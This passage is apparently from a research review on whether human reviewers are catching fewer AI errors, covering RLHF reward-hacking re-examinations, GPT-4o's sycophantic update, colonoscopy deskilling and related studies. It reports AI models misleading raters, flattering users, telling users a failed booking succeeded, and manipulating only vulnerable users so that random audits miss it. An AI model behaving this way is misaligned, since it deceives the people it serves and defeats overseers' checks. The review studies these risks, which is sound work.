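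Chandna's team also ran a version with the new model and new prompting but with the cuts to the story put back. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but there was no reward hacking in this run either. The re-examination's summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing story, yet here the hacking went away with the story still missing. The original result must have depended partly on the older model or its prompting. The team did not test which, but argues that either answer would show the result to be fragile.

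Wen's team did not accept that these were bugs. According to Chandna and colleagues, it regards the shortened texts and the reward model's limited information as part of the design, because real reviewers also work with limited information. The first author of Wen's team pointed out that human judges in earlier research on the same questions hadn't seen the full text of the story either. Chandna's team replies that those judges had other ways to check an argument and that Wen's team never mentioned these choices in the original work. Wen's team has also argued that cutting texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

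The two sides disagree mostly about what the experiment represents. It is realistic for a hurried rater to judge an argument without checking the source, but much less so for a developer to train a model to answer questions about stories the model can't read. The developer would also probably notice that the model always gave the same letter.

### What survives

The comparison between reviewers' performance on the two models is still valid. The missing text affected only the models; the reviewers could read the full story, and they did miss more of the trained model's errors. So the experiment remains good evidence that training can make errors harder to spot while reviewers' skill stays the same. The claim that this happens under ordinary RLHF is now doubtful, and so is the size of the effect. Chandna's team thinks the published figures are probably much too high.

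The programming result, though based on only ten students, has held up better, partly because nobody has retrained that model. Between 30 and 35 percent of the programming problems were also cut short, and the model was limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna's team did not expect this to explain most of the programming effect. The programming reward was also closer to the automatic tests that developers now often train on. A model that learns to pass two easy tests may also pass the few that a busy engineer thinks of.

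The repaired training run shows that the model became more accurate when it could read the story. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors became easier or harder to catch, which matters most to the software team. After training, 28 percent of the model's answers were still wrong, and Chandna's team did not ask people to judge them. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing. The team's measure of reward hacking would not detect this, because it checks whether true accuracy falls as the reward rises. No one seems to have published a repeat of the human part of the study with the story restored.

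### Approval from users

Chandna's team accepts that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in deployed systems, although with feedback from users rather than paid raters. The difference matters because paid raters are instructed to check the answer, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up may only have found it pleasant.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced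 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release raised no alarm, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some expert testers, who had practice in judging the model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and started to withdraw it three days later.

The episode is limited evidence about whether errors became harder to spot. OpenAI changed several things at once and offers its explanation as an early assessment, and nobody measured how many false statements users accepted before and after the update. The episode does show that rewarding approval can produce a model that users like at first but that is worse for them.

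In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll (who also worked on the re-examination of Wen's experiment) and colleagues studied the same incentive by repeatedly training a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other AI models. In one scenario, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentions the error. After training, the chatbot told users that the booking had worked, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

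In another scenario, only a small share of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this share was 2 percent, the model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and behaved well with the rest, so an audit of randomly chosen conversations would find almost nothing wrong. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the team used another AI model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. All the users were simulated, and the team acknowledges that some scenarios are unrealistic, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often real people would be misled.

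### Persuasion, and training without raters

Several newer experiments test whether training makes models more persuasive or less truthful, which is related to whether people catch their errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80 percent, and four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unsupported claims and statements that are true but misleading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a large experiment with human participants, covering 707 political issues and 17 models. Training that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate, though in some cases only by about 2 percentage points.

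Accuracy can fall much further when a model is rewarded only for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a small model only for changing a listener's belief. The model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. However, the listener was another AI model, and a person might have caught some of the invented claims.

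By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain in persuasiveness from training on preferences. In the experiment, 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than those of an earlier version that had learned only from conspiracy websites. A further stage, which trained the model on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, added only 0.03, a difference well within chance.

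This is some reason to doubt that preference training always makes a model more convincing. But Dalmiere and colleagues point out that the two stages used the same data, so the second may have added little to what the model learned in the first, and that a non-significant difference doesn't prove there is none. They also measured opinions on questions that have no simply wrong answer, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, so the experiment can't show whether readers would have missed more errors.

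Errors can also become harder to spot when training involves no raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model got better at the problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

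Kirchner's team then tried to restore contractors' accuracy by training the model to produce correct solutions that a much smaller model would accept. Accuracy returned to its original level, but the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only on correct answers. The team also trained the model to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. Contractors caught fewer of these as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot study that the team describes as flawed.

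The mathematics result need not contradict Wen's control, in which training on true correctness misled people much less, because the two studies measured different things. Kirchner's team counted all mistaken verdicts, including correct solutions that contractors rejected, while Wen's team looked mainly at wrong answers that reviewers approved. A solution that nobody can follow is hard to judge even if it isn't convincing. An engineer may send back code like that whether or not it is right, so this kind of training could increase false alarms in the software team's records, with or without lowering the detection rate.

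## Comparisons of errors from older and newer models

Wen's team compared one model before and after one kind of training. A new release may differ from the last one in size, data and every stage of training, so the software team can't tell which of these changes altered the errors. It can still check whether equally skilled reviewers catch fewer of the new model's errors. The cleanest test would give the same reviewers wrong answers from several releases, mixed together and unlabelled. Researchers seem to have published few such tests, and the best-known comparison of model generations measured something slightly different.

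### From no answer to a wrong answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results describe older models. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Others were also trained to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback.

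The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled words, named the largest city near another city, answered science questions and did small tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address. Zhou's team worded each question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers, which software sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers are refusals, changes of subject and output that isn't an answer.

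Larger models with more training gave more correct answers. Models trained to follow instructions also gave many more incorrect answers than raw models, because they mostly stopped avoiding questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

Reviewers' detection rate can fall because a newer model dodges fewer questions, since anyone can see that a non-answer is a failure. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, dodges 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 65 right, dodges 5 and gets 30 wrong. Reviewers notice every dodge and accept 30 percent of the wrong answers from either model. They miss 6 of the older model's 60 failures and 9 of the newer model's 35, so their detection rate falls from 90 percent to 74 percent even though the wrong answers are no more convincing than before. If the team counts only wrong answers as errors, the rate is 70 percent for both models,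 so it has to decide in advance whether a non-answer counts.

Zhou's team also tested whether people could catch the wrong answers. Volunteers from an online recruitment site marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They typically accepted between 10 and 40 percent of wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. People reliably noticed errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are easy to check even when they are hard to solve. On harder questions, people didn't reject more answers, even though they could tell that the questions were hard.

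The main results group these mistakes by the difficulty of the question, not by the model that answered it, so they show which questions people struggle to check but not whether GPT-4's mistakes were harder to catch than GPT-3's. Most of the volunteers were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of similar failures in later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples are anecdotal, and newer models have since replaced those models too.

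### When the easy errors disappear

As the software team's example showed, the detection rate can fall simply because a better model stops making the easy errors. The table below divides errors into three groups. Within each group, reviewers are assumed to be as likely to catch an error from the newer model as from the older one, and both models do the same amount of work.

| Kind of error | Chance of being caught | Older model: errors | Older model: caught | Newer model: errors | Newer model: caught |
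|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 40 | 38 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Middling | 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Subtle | 20% | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| All | | 100 | 70 | 40 | 20 |

The detection rate falls from 70 to 50 percent, as it did for the software team, but the number of errors reviewers miss also falls, from 30 to 20. The new model is better in every respect except the detection rate. If the errors had become subtler, the number of misses could have risen.

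The effect depends on the new model removing a larger share of the visible errors than of the hidden ones. If it had cut all three groups by 60 percent, the detection rate would still be 70 percent. Zhou and colleagues give some reason to doubt the natural assumption that developers fix obvious errors first. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

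However, the difficulty of a question is a poor measure of how hard its errors are to spot. A model that can add 50-digit numbers may still get 3913 plus 92 wrong. Anyone who checks the sum will find the mistake, but a person who has seen the model do much harder sums may not bother to check.

The choice of test questions can strongly affect how often people accept an AI's errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when the AI gave no sources or explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers 78.2 percent of the time and with its correct answers only 67.2 percent of the time. They were also more confident after seeing a wrong answer and spent less time on it. The researchers attribute this result to their deliberate choice of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, not to a general tendency to prefer false answers.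 On such questions, people would often have given the same wrong answer themselves.

Some of this selection may happen without anyone intending it as models improve. Zhou's team found that models were wrong more often on questions that people expected to be hard. If newer models follow the same pattern, and their remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, reviewers will face questions more like those in the reliance experiment, even if developers haven't trained the model to persuade anyone.

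One way to control for selection is to look only at questions that both models get wrong, as Wen's team did. The questions are then equally hard for reviewers, so any gap in detection must come from the answers. But these questions are probably harder than most, so the gap may be a different size for the newer model's other errors.

### Comparisons with recent models

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) comes fairly close to a comparison across model releases. Raters checked an autobiography written by a mid-2025 model against the documented record of the life it describes. The audit then used the same prompts and the same sample of 60 days to generate new text with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in 2026. Text from both newer models failed the check on every sampled day, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of the 2025 model.

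This design is good for testing whether models still make things up, but a different rater judged the 2025 text in a separate batch, so any difference could have come from the rater as well as the model. The 2025 text was also written over ten days of exchanges with a person, while each new model answered in a single response. The audit does not claim to isolate the effect of model generation. Even with the same raters throughout, it would have measured how often the models erred, not how often a reader without the records would have noticed the errors.

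*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 cases with an AI tool, for a total of 736 paired decisions. The invitation didn't disclose that the tool's answers and citations would be wrong in some cases. The same design could separate a decline in reviewer skill from errors becoming harder to spot if the cases included wrong answers from an older and a newer model, because each physician would then serve as their own comparison.

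Mathematicians have made the strongest claims that errors are becoming harder to see, perhaps because a proof can look right for many pages and fail at one step. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, says that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a basic flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. The report gives this as its reason for building a new test of how well models find issues in mathematics papers. The description is plausible and comes from people who work on the problem, but the report does not measure how often people used to find such flaws.

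*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, found no confirmed substantive errors remaining in the principal results, but it does not rule out unresolved gaps. These findings are compatible, since authors can fix a mistake once it is found, and the two sets of papers may differ. Neither paper shows a trend, because neither includes an older model's proofs.

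*IMProofBench* (2025) compares several models' proofs. The people who wrote the questions classified the errors, and logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common. Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 40 percent of its answers, while every other kind of error stayed well below 20 percent. The question writers were about as well placed as anyone to spot a bad step, so these figures don't measure how often another mathematician would have missed one, which is what matters for reviewers.

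### A grid of three generations

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a complete version of the software team's grid, but with AI models instead of people and with a different task. They used 15 models: two from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024–25 and eight from 2026. Each model wrote 1,000 short texts from the same 1,000 prompts. Each then judged whether a human or a machine had written each of these 15,000 texts and 1,000 texts by people. This produced 233,428 usable judgments.

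The table gives the miss rate, which here is the share of AI texts that detectors took for human writing.

| Detectors | Texts by 2023–24 models | Texts by 2024–25 models | Texts by 2026 models | False alarms on human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 models | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 models | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 models | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Each row shows how the same detectors did on texts by different writers. The 2024–25 detectors missed 39.6 percent of texts from their own generation but 48.1 percent of texts from 2026. The 2026 detectors also missed more of the 2026 texts. The oldest detectors did no worse on them, but they classified nearly everything as human. A change in threshold can't explain the differences along a row, because each detector was tested on the same human texts for every column, so its false alarm rate doesn't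 change. The differences down a column, where the texts stay the same and the detectors change, are much larger.

The diagonal of this table covers each generation judging its own texts. The miss rate there falls from 84.1 to 39.6 to 13.4 percent, with no sign that the newest texts were harder. Between the last two generations, better detectors lowered the miss rate by 34 or 35 percentage points and harder texts raised it by 7 to 9, depending on which change is counted first. The software team cannot make this separation because it only has results for reviewers judging output from their own period.

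Because an old model can be run again unchanged, Yuan's team could test old detectors on new texts, a combination the software team can't test. Old models aren't always available, though, and companies had withdrawn many early ones, which is partly why the oldest generation has only two.

The full grid can also be used to test the shortcut of calculating the missing cell from the other three with the Rasch model. For the last two generations, the shortcut predicts that the 2024–25 detectors would miss 61 percent of the 2026 texts, but they missed 48 percent. The Rasch model assumes that harder texts reduce every detector's performance by the same amount on the model's scale, but the 2026 texts reduced the newest detectors' performance by 0.87 and the 2024–25 detectors' by 0.35.

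Averaging may explain some of this, because detectors within a generation varied widely. Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024–25, did no better than guessing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99 percent of the time. People on one software team probably differ less, but a team that calculates its missing cell could still easily be wrong by as much as the effect it wants to measure.

The grid's method is more useful to the software team than its numbers. Text that is hard to recognise as AI writing may simply be well written and need not contain any errors. AI detectors also don't show how well people would do.

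### Subtle errors and persuasive presentation

A reader can miss an error because the flaw is hard to notice or because the writing around it makes them less suspicious. People often conflate these causes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), for instance, describes AI tools that may hallucinate less but still give wrong answers in polished, very confident language. Reviewers need a better way to look for flaws that are hard to notice, but those swayed by tone might do better just by seeing the same content in plainer words.

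*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied errors and tone separately. The researchers recruited 800 people online and showed each of them one moral situation, in a picture and a short text, with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They started from reasoning they had checked for errors, left some of it unchanged, and edited the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also reworded the reasoning to sound hedged or confident, or left the tone neutral. Each person then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

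Readers flagged 69.0 percent of the contradictions and 66.3 percent of the invented details but only 39.4 percent of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the reasoning that had no error. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions. A reader can find a contradiction in the text but has to think of what should have been there to notice an omission. Park's team notes that some readers may have noticed a missing step but not counted it as an error because they thought it was too obvious to need stating.

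Omissions also seem to be common in practice. When Park's team examined the reasoning of six AI models without adding errors, omissions were the most frequent flaw, at roughly 56 to 68 percent. An AI model classified the flaws, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it 92 percent of the time. Readers like Park's would catch 58 percent of a model's errors if these were split evenly between the three kinds, but 45 percent if eight in ten were omissions. Park's team compared different models, not successive releases, so the results can't show whether omissions are becoming a larger share of errors.

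Tone had a smaller effect. Readers flagged 50.4 percent of hedged reasoning, 47.0 percent of neutral reasoning and 40.5 percent of confident reasoning. Their agreement with the verdict and their reported trust in the AI hardly changed, so they may not have known that the tone was affecting them.

The tone figures seem to include error-free reasoning, since they average 46 percent, while readers flagged about 58 percent of the flawed reasoning. Some of the fall may therefore come from readers being less willing to flag anything, rather than less able to spot errors. However, the effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording may do most to hide the flaws that are already hardest to see. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and the errors that models make on their own may be messier.

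Most of the other experiments can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of its presentation. Zhou's volunteers and Wen's reviewers judged complete answers, so either could explain the errors they missed. The reliance experiment comes closer to measuring how plausible the wrong answer itself was, because the AI gave no explanation that could have persuaded people.

There is some evidence that newer models make more errors that resemble omissions. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes AI summaries that made broader claims than the original articles, and newer models such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse than older ones. An exaggerated summary often just leaves out a qualification, such as which patients a trial included, and still reads well. The university suggests that people who help train the models may prefer answers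 that sound widely applicable. Researchers could test whether the newer exaggerations are also harder to notice by showing the same readers summaries from older and newer models, without the original articles.

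## Experiments and clinic records on whether people lose detection skill after using AI

Wen's reviewers judged the output of two models with the same skill, so only the errors could differ. To learn whether people lose skill, researchers instead have to test the same people before and after they use AI, on material that no new model has changed. Several teams have done something close to this with news stories, programming exercises and colonoscopies. None tested engineers who review AI-written code, so their results apply to the software team only by analogy.

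### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked people to tell real news from fake in three online sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each item was a headline with a picture, and AI tools produced the fake ones. In each session, participants first judged two real and two fake items alone. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot, which could search the web and was instructed to change their minds if they were wrong, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

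Accuracy on the items people discussed with the chatbot rose by about 21 percentage points, and people who started out wrong changed their minds in 81 percent of conversations. But accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani's team concludes that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

The judgments at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill because they came two weeks after the last chat. Accuracy on them fell by only 6.8 points between weeks 0 and 4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. It was slightly higher in week 2 than in week 0. Rani's team suggests that people became dependent on the chatbot or tired during a session and partly recovered before the next one. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each of the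 two falls has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the 8.5-point gap between them has a standard error of about 6 and could easily be due to chance.

Almost all of the drop in accuracy at the end of the sessions came from fake items. Accuracy on them fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People caught fewer fakes and raised about as many false alarms as before, which looks like a loss of sensitivity in the signal detection sense. If they had only become more willing to believe everything, their accuracy on real items would have risen. But the estimate for real items is imprecise enough to allow a rise of almost 9 points over the month, so their threshold for calling an item fake may have changed as well.

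The chatbot's role in this decline is much less clear, because everyone in the study used it. People who judged news for a month without a chatbot might also have got worse, if only from boredom. Participants earned $8 a session and a $3 bonus for finishing all three, which gave them a reason to come back but not much reason to try hard. Tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session can't explain the trend by itself, because people were presumably tired at the end of the week 0 session too. But they may have lost interest sooner in the third session. Rani's team mentions fatigue as a possible cause and says a group without AI would have helped.

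The items are another weak point. The study used only 49, and in each session each person judged just two new fakes before the chat and two after it. Rani's team distributed the items across the three sessions and chose each person's items at random, but the main text describes no step to make the sessions equally hard. If everyone drew from the same pool each time, easy and hard fakes should have roughly evened out across 67 people. If each session had its own share of the pool, that share held only about eight fakes, and two or three unusually convincing ones in week 4 could have produced much of the fall. So harder-to-spot fakes remain a possible explanation, even though no new model arrived during the study. Rani's team could have ruled this out by giving each set of items to a third of the participants in each session.

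Eighteen of the 67 participants began the month sceptical of the AI and came to believe it was teaching them, but the group as a whole got worse.

### Comparison groups without AI

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that did include people who had no AI help. The researchers built a fact-checking system, also called Althea, and recruited 961 American adults online to judge claims about politics, health and international relations as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. One group read Althea's verdict with its sources, another used Althea to explore the evidence step by step, a third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked the claims themselves, using any websites or tools they liked. About ten days later, the researchers tested returning participants without Althea on claims that nobody in the study had seen.

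| Group | Accuracy right after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Read Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |

On new claims, the two groups that had used Althea did about as well as the group that had read unrelated news. One session with the AI therefore seems to have taught people nothing they could use without it, but it didn't noticeably harm them either. Each difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a small loss is still possible. A single session is also much less exposure to AI than a month of sessions or two years of daily work.

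Churina's team also retested every group except the self-searchers on five claims from the first session. The news group had used no AI in the study, but the accuracy of those who came back fell from 58.2 percent to 49.3 percent in ten days. That 8.9-point drop is larger than the 6.8-point drop that Rani's team found at the start of sessions. Some decline on repeated tests seems to be normal, and a study in which everyone uses AI can't separate it from any decline that AI causes.

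The people who searched for themselves did far better than the others on new claims. This would fit the view that people build a lasting skill only by doing the work, but the evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. Churina's team recruited this group later than the others, so its members weren't randomly assigned. Only 45.8 percent returned for the second test, against 67 to 75 percent in the other groups, and those who returned may have been the most motivated. The researchers also didn't record which tools the group used, so some members may have asked a chatbot.

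### Learning a skill with AI

Rani's and Churina's participants already had some ability to judge news. Reviewers also have to learn new skills as software and engineering tools change. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the term for novices who never become good at something.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had to complete two tasks with Trio, and the researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes the group as mostly junior.

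Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so spending less time with the material probably doesn't explain its lower scores.

The quiz had three types of question, and the gap was largest on debugging, which Shen and Tamkin define as identifying errors in code and working out their causes. Of the skills measured in these studies, debugging is the closest to what a code reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. But the gap was smallest on code reading, which takes up most of a reviewer's time. Both findings are tentative because the quiz had only 14 questions and the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown in advance.

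How people used the AI seems to have mattered as well. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. Four who repeatedly had it check or fix their code averaged 24 percent. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who had it do their debugging may already have been struggling.

Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study that tested 55 students twice, the second time after a delay, and those who had worked without AI did better both times. Immediately after the session, 85 percent of the group without AI could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 48 percent of the AI group. The group without AI had also spent about 24 minutes on the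 tasks, compared with 16 for the AI group, which may explain some of the difference. Recalling code is also very different from finding errors in it.

If these results carry over to the workplace and the software team's engineers learn a new library with AI in the second year, they may miss errors in code that uses it while doing as well as ever on a frozen set of errors from before the library existed. These misses would count as harder errors in the two-by-two grid, because engineers with first-year skill didn't know the library either. But the engineers might have caught the errors if they had learned the library another way.

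Shen and Tamkin's early trials also show how hard it is to measure unaided skill online. In one trial, 35 percent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about a quarter of participants did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers then switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. People in the news studies also worked online, and if some of them looked up answers during the unaided tests, their scores would be a poor measure of their skill. Churina's self-search group had just practised looking things up, so lookups during the test might explain part of its lead.

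### Why colonoscopy records are informative

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Clinics have started using AI software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

Colonoscopy records are useful because polyps, unlike the errors in AI-written code, don't change when a new version of the software arrives. If endoscopists find fewer polyps without AI than they used to, the decline is much less likely to be caused by polyps becoming harder to spot.

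Nobody knows how many polyps an endoscopist has missed, so clinics record the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Unlike the software team's detection rate, it counts many patients who have no adenoma to find. It falls if endoscopists miss more adenomas, but also if the patients change and fewer of them have adenomas.

Detection rates depend partly on which patients are examined. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 percent of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. If the check-up group's share of all patients fell by 10 percentage points and the bowel disease group's share rose by the same amount, the overall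 detection rate would drop by about 4 points with no change in anyone's skill.

### Opposite results from Poland and Norway

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied past records from four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI. Sánchez (2026) reviews the study and gives its figures in *Augmentation or erosion?* The 19 endoscopists had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had the software on some days but not on others (Scientific American, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Budzyń's team compared only the colonoscopies done without AI.

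The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the same share of patients had adenomas in both periods, the endoscopists became about a fifth less likely to find one in a patient who had any. If that share was 40 percent, for example, they found an adenoma in 71 percent of the patients who had one before AI and 56 percent afterwards, a drop not much smaller than the software team's.

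The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so the season, a gradual trend or a change in patients could also have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń's team adjusted for other factors, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI arrived, but the adjustment could only account for differences that the clinics recorded. Endoscopists also still did some colonoscopies without the software after it arrived. If they tended to use it on days when more patients were likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find.

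Pedersen's team followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after the clinics took it away. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Before it began, six of the endoscopists had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

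| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Pedersen's team found no significant difference in either group between the phases before and after AI, and concluded that the endoscopists had neither learned anything lasting from the software nor lost any skill by using it. Six of the 13 did worse after AI than before it, about as many as expected by chance.

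The result for the inexperienced group is weaker than it looks. Pedersen's team adjusted for patient differences only when its first analysis suggested that the phase mattered. That analysis didn't suggest this for the phases before and after AI, so the comparison between them accounts for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. In the inexperienced group, the share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26 to 15 percent and the typical patient was older, and both changes tend to raise the rate. Given the study's rates for each type of patient, the change in reasons for examination alone would have added about 3 points.

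Three of the seven also did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, although each endoscopist had aimed for at least 100. All three had started with below-average rates, so the group's average rose partly because they did a smaller share of the colonoscopies. If each of the seven had done the same share in the last phase as in the first, the final rate would have been about 30 percent, slightly below the starting rate.

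These endoscopists were also still gaining experience, and about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged result could hide a loss of skill or a failure to develop it. Pedersen's team also raises this problem, but cites research in which trainees' rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies.

The experienced endoscopists are a better test of deskilling because they had less left to learn, and changes in their patients would have shifted the detection rate by less than a percentage point. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the rate would have fallen from 28 percent to about 23 percent, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

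### Why the two studies may disagree

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. The Polish endoscopists' adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. That interval overlaps the one for the experienced Norwegians, and the gap between the two estimates is about the largest that chance would normally produce. The Norwegian study was larger, but Pedersen's team had planned its size to detect a 5-point improvement when AI was introduced, and the inexperienced group was well below the planned size in the last phase.

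Pedersen's team emphasizes timing most in explaining why the two studies differ. When Budzyń's team measured unaided work in Poland, the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. The studies could both be right if people rely on the software while they have it and recover once they stop. The Norwegian study might also have missed a short-lived loss. Nine of its 13 endoscopists each did more than 80 colonoscopies in the last phase, so poor detection in the first 20 would have made little difference to the average.

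Budzyń's team gives an explanation that fits this account. Scientific American quotes the team as saying that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That describes a loss of effort more than a loss of ability. An endoscopist who knows she will have the software again tomorrow may search less thoroughly today, although she could still find the polyp if she looked. Pedersen's team also mentions research in which endoscopists' eyes traveled a shorter distance when they had AI, a habit that might carry over to days without it.

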